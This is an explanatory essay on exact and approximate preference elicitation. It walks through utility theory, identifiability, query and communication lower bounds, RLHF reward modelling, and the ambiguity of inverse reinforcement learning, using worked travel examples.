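# Exact and approximate preference elicitation: the impossibility results and what they mean for learning values from human feedback

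## What it means to elicit a preference exactly or approximately

Preference elicitation means using an agent's choices, answers or behaviour to try to find out what it wants. The agent is usually a person, and the aim is usually to decide something on that person's behalf. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare hypothetical results of a transplant system, which differed in such things as deaths on the waiting list and equity, and then computed an allocation policy to suit the answers. AI developers do something similar when they train a language model on people's judgements of its replies.

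Theorists have proved that no procedure can elicit preferences exactly in general. Their proofs rely on five kinds of obstacle: too few questions, answers that fit several preferences, unknown errors by the respondent, incentives to misreport, and the pooling of people who differ. "Exact" can refer to more than one requirement, and whether an approximate answer gets around an obstacle depends on which one is meant.

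### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Ana is choosing a holiday among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, three destinations taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Her ranking is a preference relation, which specifies, for any two alternatives, which is at least as good for her. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) defines a preference as complete and transitive. Completeness means that Ana can compare every pair. Transitivity means that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. Both conditions have critics. Against completeness, *Decision Theory* gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, which a reasonable person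 might decline to rank.

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative so that better alternatives get higher numbers. If there are finitely many alternatives, a preference has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent Ana's ranking, and so do 1, 50 and 51. The ranking is only ordinal, so a travel agent can learn from it which trip is better but not by how much.

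Cardinal information, which includes how much Ana prefers one destination to another, takes a different sort of question. Suppose the airline sells a standby ticket to Cardiff that turns into a ticket to Amsterdam if the Cardiff flight is full. The travel agent offers Ana a choice between Bangkok for certain and the standby ticket, and varies the chance of a seat on the Cardiff flight until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a 75% chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The calculation assumes that Ana values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the sum of each result's utility multiplied by its probability, here 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions on preferences over gambles under which a person chooses as if she valued them this way.

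### Which changes to the numbers are harmless

If Ana only ever chooses between trips she is certain to get, changing the numbers doesn't affect her choices as long as their order stays the same. For example, squaring 0, 0.75 and 1 gives 0, 0.5625 and 1, which rank the trips the same way.

Squaring the utilities can change which gamble Ana should choose, even though it keeps the trips in the same order. By the original numbers, a standby ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff is worth 0.6, less than Bangkok's 0.75, so she should take Bangkok. By the squared numbers, the ticket is still worth 0.6 but Bangkok is worth only 0.5625, so she should take the ticket. The only changes that never affect choices between gambles are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. For example, multiplying Ana's utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives the trips scores of 1, 4 and 5, and every comparison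 between gambles comes out as before. Arbital's *Utility function* describes what such changes preserve as the relative size of intervals. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff both before and after this rescaling.

Exact elicitation recovers an agent's true preference up to changes that affect no decision, so it never determines unique numbers. People who need definite numbers pick a convention. Zilberstein and colleagues represent each respondent's preference as a list of weights, one for each objective of the transplant system. Because doubling all the weights leaves the preference unchanged, they fix the scale in advance, for example by making the weights sum to one.

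The freedom to rescale also prevents comparisons between people. Ana and a friend may make the same choice about every trip and every standby ticket, even if one of them would love Cardiff and the other would merely find it the least bad option. Their choices therefore can't show whose pleasure is greater.

How much imprecision is harmless depends on which decisions the preferences will inform. A travel agent with no standby tickets to sell does not need the figure 0.75. Much of the work on elicitation therefore aims for less than full reconstruction. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) credits Blum and colleagues (2004) with treating elicitation as a search for one good outcome using as few questions as possible, and takes the same approach to finding a lottery that everyone in a group can accept.

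### Policies, rewards and regret

Now suppose a booking program buys Ana one ticket each day from those on sale. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "buy Cardiff if it is on sale, otherwise Bangkok". Machine learning researchers call a utility function over situations, actions or responses a reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lays out the standard setting in full. In that setting, one action leads to the next situation, rewards add up along the way (often with later ones counting for less), and the value of a policy is its expected total reward. Ana's program makes a single purchase, so its value is the expected utility of the trip it buys.

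Regret is how much worse the chosen policy does, by the true reward, than the best available policy. Suppose Cardiff is on sale four days in five. The policy above is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. A program that falls back on Amsterdam instead is worth 0.8, so its regret is 0.15. This number is meaningful only relative to a fixed scale. If Ana's utilities run from 1 to 5, the same mistake has a regret of 0.6.

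An error in the learned utility and the regret it causes are different quantities. Suppose the program puts Bangkok at 0.6 when the true value is 0.75. If Ana is choosing between trips that are certain, the error causes no regret, because the program still ranks them correctly. But if the alternative is a standby ticket with a 70% chance of Cardiff, worth 0.7, the program buys that instead of Bangkok, and Ana loses 0.05. An equal error in the other direction, putting Bangkok at 0.9, would cause no regret because the program would correctly choose Bangkok.

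### Three demands in the word "exact"

Suppose the program has to learn where Bangkok falls on a preference scale between Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Someone who calls its procedure exact is making three separate claims.

One is that the data determine a single preference. No number of answers about guaranteed trips would show whether Bangkok belongs at 0.75 or at 0.25. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, free of sampling noise, would determine it uniquely. Ana's number is identifiable from answers about standby tickets but not from answers about guaranteed trips.

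Another claim is that a finite procedure finds the preference, which identifiability does not guarantee. Chambers and colleagues separately ask what an infinite set of choices determines and how close a long but finite experiment can get. Even a single number can be identifiable without a finite procedure finding it exactly. The program can ask whether Ana prefers Bangkok to a standby ticket with a 50% chance of Cardiff, then move to 75% or 25% depending on her answer, and keep halving the range this way. If her true number is two thirds, the program gets closer with more questions but never reaches it exactly.

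The last claim is about motive, since Ana may have reasons to give false answers. If the program adds a surcharge to trips that a customer seems to love, she can save money by sounding less keen on Cardiff. A procedure is incentive compatible when answering truthfully is in the respondent's interest, and strictly incentive compatible when every lie leaves her worse off. A procedure can meet the other two demands in full and still return the wrong preference, because it recovers the one Ana pretended to have.

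Approximate elicitation relaxes each of these with a tolerance of its own.

Approximate elicitation accepts any answer within a distance ε (epsilon) of the true preference, so the data need only narrow the truth to a small region instead of fixing it exactly. With a tolerance of 0.01, the halving can stop after six answers, when the range is 1/64 wide and its midpoint is within 0.01 of Ana's number wherever in the range that number lies. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the general rule that the number of questions in such a search grows like log(1/ε), so a hundredfold gain in precision takes about seven more questions. Learning several weights takes more. Zilberstein and colleagues show that d weights require at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons, and their own procedure used roughly 40 per participant. The guaranteed error also depends on how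 the weights are normalised, and switching between the two methods they use can multiply it by the square root of d.

Allowing a failure probability δ (delta) means that a finite procedure doesn't have to succeed every time, which matters when answers are noisy. If Ana gives the answer that matches her preference four times in five, independently each time, then a program that asks once is wrong 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers reduces the error to about 10%, and the majority of nine reduces it to 2%, but it never reaches zero. Repetition also works only because Ana is right more often than wrong. If she were consistently wrong about standby tickets, asking again would make the program more confident in the wrong answer. Noise also tends to be greatest on the most useful questions. The Stanford course shows that under the usual model of noisy answers, the most informative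 question is the one a respondent is equally likely to answer either way.

Researchers model noise in different ways. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a participant can err only when the utilities of two outcomes are within a fixed margin of each other. In the model common in AI training, errors can occur however large the difference in utility, but they become rarer as it grows.

The tolerance for dishonesty, τ (tau), is an upper limit on what a person can gain by lying. If no false answer could save Ana more than €5, the procedure is incentive compatible up to τ = €5, and a customer with even modest scruples will tell the truth. The tolerance limits how much Ana can gain by lying, but not how far her lie can be from the truth. If a wild exaggeration would leave her within a euro of where an honest answer would, the program can learn something far from the truth even when τ is small.

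### When two preferences produce the same data

Most of the impossibility proofs use an indistinguishability argument. Suppose Ben ranks the trips in the same order as Ana, but has Bangkok at 0.25 where she has it at 0.75. The program asks only about trips that are certain to happen, so it gets the same answers from both.

Take any method at all for turning those data into a verdict, including one that tosses coins. Because the data are the same, the method returns "0.75" with the same probability whichever customer it is facing, and likewise "0.25". A verdict cannot be both, so the two probabilities add up to at most one. The first is the method's chance of being right about Ana, and the second its chance of being right about Ben:

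chance of being right if the customer is Ana + chance of being right if the customer is Ben ≤ 1

So in at least one of the two cases, the method fails at least half the time. This is true no matter how much computing power the method has or how many answers about certain trips it uses.

The same argument applies to decisions as well as verdicts. If the program must choose between Bangkok and a standby ticket with a 50% chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is better for Ana by 0.25 and the ticket is better for Ben by 0.25. If the program chooses Bangkok with probability p, Ana's expected regret is 0.25 × (1 − p) and Ben's is 0.25 × p. These sum to 0.25 for every p, so at least one of them has an expected regret of 0.125 or more.

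Ana's and Ben's numbers are 0.5 apart, so a verdict of 0.5 is within 0.25 of both, and a program allowed an error of ε = 0.25 can satisfy them both without telling them apart. For any smaller ε, no single verdict is close enough to both, and the argument still applies unchanged. Accepting an approximate answer therefore removes the obstacle only if all the preferences that fit the same data are close enough together for one answer to be within the tolerance of every one of them.

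Often the data from two preferences are similar but not identical. For this case, the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove that the two chances of error add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any one event. Identical data have TV = 0, which gives the bound above. Suppose the program asks Ana or Ben a single question about the 50% standby ticket, and each of them answers in line with their preference four times in five. Ana picks Bangkok with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2, so TV is 0.6 and the two error chances must sum to at least 0.4. A program that takes the answer at face value errs 20% of the time in each case, so its error chances sum to exactly 0.4 and no method can do better. More questions of this kind bring TV closer to 1 and the errors closer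 to zero, but questions about trips that are certain leave TV at zero, however many the program asks.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Value learning means building a system that infers what people want and acts on it. The most prominent example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers as people would like. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt, the action is a response, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual three steps.

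Developers first fine-tune the model on responses written by people, so that it follows instructions. Next they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, the prompt asks for the name of South Africa's president. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The rater chose the second. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses earn high scores. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned version, because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit flaws in the reward model.

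The step from choices to scores depends on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A and r(B) for that of response B. Then

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training finds the reward function that makes the choices people made most probable.

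A single choice is ordinal: it shows which response someone preferred, but not by how much. The formula provides cardinal information by converting how often people disagree with one another or with themselves into the size of the gap between two responses. A 73–27 split implies a small gap, and a 95–5 split implies a large one. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that choices follow the formula.

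Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the formula's predictions because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Doubling the scores does change them. A 73% prediction becomes 88%, and developers can detect the difference from the raters' choices. The scale was purely a convention in Ana's case, but here the noise in people's answers sets the unit. That unit matters in the last step, when developers weigh reward against the penalty for drift, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

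Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone to shape a model after its initial training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the method for qualities a program can't check, such as tone and style. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

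With respect to the three demands, the raters' comparisons are finite in number, they determine rewards only up to a constant and only if the formula holds, and the procedure assumes that raters report what they think. Kaufmann and colleagues point out another assumption that usually goes unstated, that the learned reward has the same best policy as the true one. Developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons and then use it to train a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well may still produce a poor policy.

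## What a finite number of honest answers can reveal

Assume for now that Ana always answers truthfully and never makes a mistake. A program is measuring how much she values a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. She likes some sure sum between $0 and $100 exactly as much as this gamble, and the program searches for that sum by asking her to choose between the gamble and various sure sums.

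Say the sum is $38.20. The program first offers $50, and Ana takes the money, so the sum must be lower. It then offers $25, and she prefers the gamble. She also prefers the gamble to $37.50, but then accepts $43.75, $40.63, $39.06 and $38.28. After these seven answers, the sum must lie between $37.50 and $38.28. That range is 78 cents wide, so any figure in it is within a dollar of the true sum. If the program reports the midpoint of the range, it can stop after six answers.

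Choosing better questions would not guarantee that the program finds the exact figure. Seven answers can come out in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so a program that asks seven questions can reach at most 128 different verdicts, and one that asks n questions can reach at most 2ⁿ. There are infinitely many sums between $0 and $100, so most of them match no verdict, however large n is. If the program knew that Ana's sum was a whole number of cents, there would be only 10,001 candidates, and it could find the right one with 14 questions.

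Halving works this well because the program assumes that Ana prefers more money to less. When she takes $50, it concludes that she would also take $60 or $90, so one answer settles many other questions. Without such an assumption, a program can keep collecting answers and get no closer to a person's true preferences.

### More answers without a better approximation

In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues show this with the numbers from 0 to 1 as the alternatives. Suppose Ana always prefers the larger of two numbers. An experimenter who doesn't know this gives her pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1 to compare, in an order that eventually reaches every pair. The experimenter assumes only that Ana's preference is continuous, meaning that if she strictly prefers x to y, she also prefers anything close enough to x to anything close enough to y.

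The infinite list of answers would determine Ana's ranking exactly. For example, a continuous preference that put 0 strictly above 1 would also put every fraction close enough to 0 above every fraction close enough to 1, and her answers about those fractions would contradict it. Chambers and colleagues prove that only one continuous preference agrees with all the answers, so Ana's preference is identifiable.

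Now suppose the experimenter stops after a finite number of questions. Let m be the smallest number that came up in any of them, which must be greater than zero. Consider a preference with these utilities:

u(x) = x, if x is at least m

u(x) = 2 − (2 − m)x/m, if x is less than m

The utility starts at 2, falls in a straight line until it equals m at x = m, and then equals x from there on. It has no jumps, so the preference is continuous. It also fits every answer Ana gave, because all the numbers she saw were at least m, and utility rises with x in that range. But u(0) is 2 and u(1) is 1, so the preference ranks 0 above 1. If the smallest number she has seen is 0.01, it ranks everything below about 0.005 above 1. Her answer to a question comparing 0.001 with 1 would rule it out, but the same formula with m = 0.001 gives another preference that fits all her answers. The function is a slight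 variant of one in a later version of the paper, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*.

This false preference is wrong only in a small region near 0, which shrinks as the questions continue, but Chambers and colleagues also construct false preferences that are wrong everywhere. They cut the interval into cells so narrow that no two tested numbers share one. Within each cell, the utility rises to 2 and falls to −2, but at the tested number it takes a value between 0 and 1, chosen to put all the tested numbers in the right order. The resulting preference fits every answer, but every alternative is right next to one ranked at the very top and another ranked at the very bottom.

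Chambers and colleagues count two preferences as close if every comparison that holds in one ("x is at least as good as y") has a near neighbour that holds in the other. By this measure, the swinging preferences approach total indifference as the cells narrow, because every comparison has a near neighbour that holds in them. The construction works whatever Ana's true preference is. An experimenter who picks some continuous preference that fits the data could therefore conclude, after a million answers, that Ana hardly cares about anything.

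Accepting an approximate answer does not help here, because the preferences that fit the data stay far apart after any finite number of questions.

### What monotonicity rules out

Chambers and colleagues exclude such preferences by requiring monotonicity, which means that an alternative with more of everything is better. For the numbers from 0 to 1, monotonicity would settle the ranking without any questions. If Ana is choosing between packages of holiday days and spending money, the program still has to find out how she trades one against the other.

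Suppose Ana strictly prefers package x to package y. By continuity, she would also prefer a slightly poorer version of x to a slightly richer version of y. If the experiment's packages come arbitrarily close to every possible package, Ana will eventually face such a pair and choose the poorer version of x. Any monotone preference that fits this answer must rank x above y, because x is better than its poorer version and y is worse than its richer version. The same answer settles a whole region of comparisons, as in the halving example.

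With this requirement, Chambers and colleagues prove that any continuous, monotone preferences that fit the answers converge to Ana's own. They prove a similar result for lotteries over sums of money, where one lottery counts as "more" than another if it gives a better chance of reaching each amount. If nobody knows in advance that Ana has a monotone preference, either the set of monotone preferences that fit her answers shrinks until all of them are within any given tolerance of each other, or at some point none fits and the experimenter learns that Ana has no monotone preference. The theorems do not give the number of questions this takes.

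For some choices there is no agreed meaning of "more". Chambers and colleagues give the example of school places, where monotonicity would require all families to rank the schools the same way. Ana's destinations are similar, because the travel agent is trying to find out whether she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. Convergence is still possible, because with finitely many prizes it is enough to assume that she values gambles at their expected utility and isn't indifferent between all of them.

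The later version of the paper gives a more general condition with two parts. First, each candidate preference must be "locally strict", which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out thick bands of indifference. Second, the set of candidates must be closed, so a sequence of preferences in the set cannot converge to one outside it. The set of all locally strict preferences on the numbers from 0 to 1 is not closed, because the functions above that dip near 0 represent locally strict preferences that converge to one in which 0 ties with everything.

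### From rankings to utilities, and from perfect answers to noisy ones

A program can learn Ana's preferences perfectly and still fail to settle on a utility function that represents them. Suppose it has already found that her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1. It could output those numbers after the first question, half of each after the second, a third of each after the third, and so on. Each output would represent her preferences over gambles exactly, but the numbers would approach 0, 0 and 0, which represent indifference among the three cities.

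Fixing the scale solves the problem in this example, but not in general. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues show that every sequence of monotone rankings that fits the data converges to the true one, but for utilities they prove only that some suitably chosen sequence does. The difference matters to economists, who often want a utility function of a particular form, such as one in which a single number measures a person's aversion to risk. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) argue that a utility function of the desired form can't always be recovered, even if each preference has only one. But they also prove that, for payments that depend on uncertain events, an experiment that recovers the preference also recovers a utility function from the standard families, assuming people prefer to be paid more in every event. If Ana maximises expected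 utility, for example, the experimenter can learn how likely she thinks the events are and how she values money.

The later version of the first paper also allows for mistakes. Ana now sees pairs drawn at random and may choose the wrong alternative, but she is always more likely to choose the one she prefers. The program selects the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest of her answers. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with enough answers, this estimate is almost certain to be within any given distance of her true preference. The method doesn't require information about how often Ana errs or on which pairs.

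The number of answers can be very large, however. For expected-utility preferences over d prizes, with gambles drawn uniformly, the number that guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ is at most on the order of

ln(1/δ) / ε^(8(d − 1) + 4k)

Here k describes how reliably Ana chooses between nearly tied gambles. It is 0 if her chance of choosing correctly always stays above 50% by some fixed margin, and 1 if that margin shrinks in proportion to the difference in utility. With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of answers that guarantees success by about a million. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number. The formula is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be far smaller. By comparison, halving the error in the coin-toss example took just one more question.

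### Supplied questions and chosen questions

Halving also benefits from letting the program choose its own questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies how much this matters. In its model, each alternative has a score between 0 and 1 on each of m features, and its utility is a weighted sum of those scores, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The program's goal might be to predict Ana's choices between new pairs from the same source, or to recover her weights.

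The program can learn to predict Ana's answers from pairs that someone else has supplied, as long as she makes no mistakes. To have probability 1 − δ of getting at most a fraction ε of new comparisons wrong, it needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε answers.

Recovering the weights from supplied pairs can be impossible, even with unlimited answers. Suppose Ana's trips are scored on comfort and cheapness, and one trip in every pair is better on both. Ana always chooses that trip, whatever her weights. The program can predict these choices perfectly but can't determine whether she cares only about comfort or only about cheapness. Its safest guess is equal weights, which is about 0.71 from the truth in either case. These questions reveal nothing about her weights because monotonicity, which made convergence possible earlier, already implies the answers.

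A program that can design its own pairs avoids this problem. Let w be the weight that Ana gives to comfort, and suppose the program wants to know whether w is greater than some number t. It offers her two trips, one ahead by 1 − t in comfort and the other ahead by t in cheapness. The difference in utility is

w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t = w − t

So Ana chooses the more comfortable trip exactly when w is greater than t. The program can start with t = 0.5 and halve the range of possible w with each answer. For m features, Ge and colleagues repeat the search in m − 1 directions and recover all the weights to within ε using on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula in their proof gives about 65 questions, up to a constant factor. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 adds only about 30 more.

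The method requires alternatives with whatever features the program specifies. A travel agent can adjust the price of a trip, but an AI developer would struggle to write two replies that differ by a prescribed amount on every feature a reward model uses. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In practice, developers often have to choose the most useful questions from a limited stock. A respondent who realises that her answers affect later questions may also have a reason to distort those answers.

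Noise makes prediction harder. If the supplied pairs are nearly tied, Ana's answers are barely better than coin tosses. Ge and colleagues show that the number of answers needed can then grow exponentially with 1/ε, in the Bradley–Terry model among others, but that prediction becomes feasible again if the pairs are sufficiently well spread out.

But noise can make the weights easier to recover. If Ana's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, how often she chooses the better trip depends on how much better it is, so even a pair in which one trip is better on both features gives the program information about the weights. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that the error after n answers shrinks like √((m + log(1/δ))/n) when the pairs differ in enough ways to separate all the weights.

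If the program chooses its own questions, it can deal with noise by repeating each one and taking the majority answer. But halving leads it towards the questions on which Ana is closest to indifferent. With two features and a tolerance of 0.01, the Bradley–Terry model gives her only a 50.25% chance of answering correctly when two options' utilities differ by exactly that much. Ge and colleagues' bound is then on the order of 160,000 answers, compared with six if she never errs. The noise in this example is severe, since utilities run from 0 to 1 and Ana answers correctly only 73% of the time even when the difference is as large as possible.

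### When there are too many values to communicate

Ten weights are few enough to learn one at a time, but people often value things in combination. For example, Ana may value a concert ticket only if she also gets a flight. A flight, a hotel room and a concert ticket form seven possible bundles. L items form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion when L is 30.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, ask whether a procedure could find the division of such items among several people with the highest total value without learning all of these values, if everyone answers honestly. They prove that any procedure that finds this division must also reveal prices at which each person likes her own share best. In general, this requires a separate price for every bundle, so the procedure has to communicate at least as much as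 a full description of one person's values.

A short argument for two people shows why this is unavoidable. Suppose Ben's values mirror Ana's, so that he gains exactly as much value from receiving any items as she loses by giving them up. Every division then has the same total value. Suppose Carla and Dev are another mirrored pair and send exactly the same messages as Ana and Ben. Each person's messages depend only on their own values and the messages already sent. If Ana were paired with Dev, or Carla with Ben, they would therefore send those same messages too, and the procedure would choose the same division for all four pairs.

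That division is best for Ana and Dev only if Ana's value minus Carla's value is largest for the bundle Ana receives. It is best for Carla and Ben only if this difference is smallest for that same bundle. Both can be true only if the difference is the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so Ana and Carla must have identical values. People with different values must therefore produce different messages, so the messages contain a complete description of Ana's values.

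Whether an approximate answer is cheaper depends on what the procedure can assume about people's values. If it can assume nothing, one cheap option is to give everything to whoever values the full set most. With two people, this guarantees at least half of the highest possible total, because each of them values the full set at least as much as their share of the best division. Nisan and Segal prove that any better guarantee requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with L. They find a similar barrier for averages: for some probability distributions over people's values, even doing better on average takes exponential communication. With more structure, the results are different:

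| What the procedure can assume | Finding the best division | Accepting an approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the values | Exponential in L | Still exponential for any guarantee better than selling everything as one bundle |
| Each extra item adds less value than the one before | Exponential in L | No method keeps the cost polynomial in both L and 1/ε |
| Items are substitutes in a strict technical sense | Polynomial in L, with one price per item | Not needed |
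| All the items are identical | As many numbers as there are items | On the order of log L bits for any fixed tolerance |

Accepting an approximate answer helps most when the items are identical. An exact procedure must learn the value of one item, two items, three items and so on, but one that allows a small error can skip most of these values.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In his model, N agents, both people and AI systems, discuss M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in and exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other. They may fail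 to reach this agreement with probability δ.

Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, any procedure needs at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power the agents have. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The minimum grows without limit as ε approaches zero, but slowly, since tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. A larger tolerance therefore reduces the number of bits needed per objective, but not the number of objectives.

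The number of states also matters for a narrower class of procedures, in which the agents first reconcile their initial beliefs and no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. Under some further conditions on what the agents know at the start, the minimum becomes M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. D can be large, since twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states. Accepting a less precise agreement does not reduce the Dν term, which does not contain ε.

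In Nayebi's model, agents with unlimited computing power can still reach agreement with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most on the order of M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For agents with limited computing power, his upper bound on the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should focus on a small set of objectives. His lower bounds support this if people's values are a long list of unrelated objectives, but the bounds describe the worst case. If many objectives depend on a few underlying weights, as in the model that Ge and colleagues use, learning those weights could be enough to learn all of those objectives. Nayebi's model also measures only whether the agents agree. An AI system and its users could come within ε of each other on every objective and still share a mistaken belief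 about how a decision would turn out.

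## Different reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Even if a program can watch Ana indefinitely and has an exact model of how she turns her preferences into choices, several reward functions can fit everything she does.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let the value of an action be the expected total reward from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every situation,

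value of the action the policy picks ≥ value of every other action

If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition holds for every policy. Someone who cared about nothing could behave exactly as Ana does, so no amount of watching her can rule out the zero reward.

Assuming that Ana cares about something excludes the zero reward but leaves infinitely many others. Each value is a weighted sum of rewards, so if two reward functions meet the condition, every mixture of them does too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate that makes the policy's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, while favouring simple reward functions. This gives the program a definite answer, but Ana's behaviour supports the other candidates equally well.

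### Two explanations for one walk

Ana is visiting Cardiff. Each morning she can stay in her hotel, A, or walk to a market, B. The market leads only to a park, C, where the walk ends. Every day she walks from A through B to C.

Suppose Ana chooses to take a walk that visits both the market and the park instead of staying in. A reward function that gives 10 for reaching the market and nothing for anything else fits her choice, and so does one that gives 10 only for reaching the park. Under both, the walk is worth 10 and staying in is worth nothing. A reward of 5 for each place gives the same totals. Observing a thousand more walks would not help a guide program tell these functions apart, because Ana can't visit the market without also visiting the park.

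Then the market opens a door to a bookshop, D, where a walk can also end. The program knows that the bookshop is worth 1 to her. If she comes for the market, she already has her 10 when she gets to the door, and she should go on to the bookshop for a total of 11. If she comes for the park, she should ignore the door, since the bookshop would give her 1 instead of 10. If the program guesses wrong, she gets 1 less in the first case and 9 less in the second.

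### Reward shaping

Engineers often add rewards for progress so that a learning program finds its goal sooner. This can backfire. A program that earns a point whenever it enters the market may spend all day walking in and out. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of addition that never changes which policies are optimal. It uses a potential, Φ (phi), which can be any function that gives each situation a number:

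new reward for a step = old reward + γ × Φ(where the step ends) − Φ(where the step starts)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the proportion of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The additions cancel along a walk because each step subtracts, for leaving a point, what the previous step added for arriving there. If the potential is zero wherever a walk can end, the additions sum to −Φ(starting point), which is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

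Shaping can turn one of the guide's explanations into the other. If there is no discounting (γ = 1) and Φ is −10 at the market and zero everywhere else, the reward for reaching the market becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for going on to the park becomes 0 + 10 = 10.

The two explanations disagree about the door because the plain "10 for reaching the park" leaves out part of the shaping, not because of shaping itself. The same potential also adds 10 to the step from the market to the bookshop, which makes that step worth 11, so the shaped reward still recommends the bookshop. Nobody could walk from the market to the bookshop while the program was watching Ana, so its data did not constrain the reward for that step.

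### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity about the reward that affects no decision from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. They study an agent that acts indefinitely and whose reward depends only on its current state.

Amin and Singh call two reward functions equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. As with Ana's utilities for gambles, this happens exactly when the functions differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, so no experiment can distinguish them.

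No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave just like one with real goals. A method that always recognised indifference would therefore sometimes mistake an agent with goals for an indifferent one. For this reason, Amin and Singh require the right answer only when the agent prefers some states to others.

The ambiguity between the market and the park is different because the program can remove it by watching Ana after the door opens. Amin and Singh show how much such experiments can reveal if the experimenter fully controls where each action leads. With 100 places, the experimenter first pairs them up and lets the agent either stay or switch, which halves the number of candidates for the best place. Seven such environments find the best place and seven more find the worst. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there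 and a gamble between the best and the worst, the same kind of choice Ana faced with the standby ticket. Six rounds, each halving the uncertainty, bring the error below 0.01. All the places can share these rounds, since the agent's policy includes a choice for each one. The procedure takes about 20 environments, and in general the number grows like log(d/ε) for d places and an error of ε.

Few experimenters have this much control. In a simulation, Amin and Singh let the learner change only the walls of a 100-square maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. The learner did better when it chose a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

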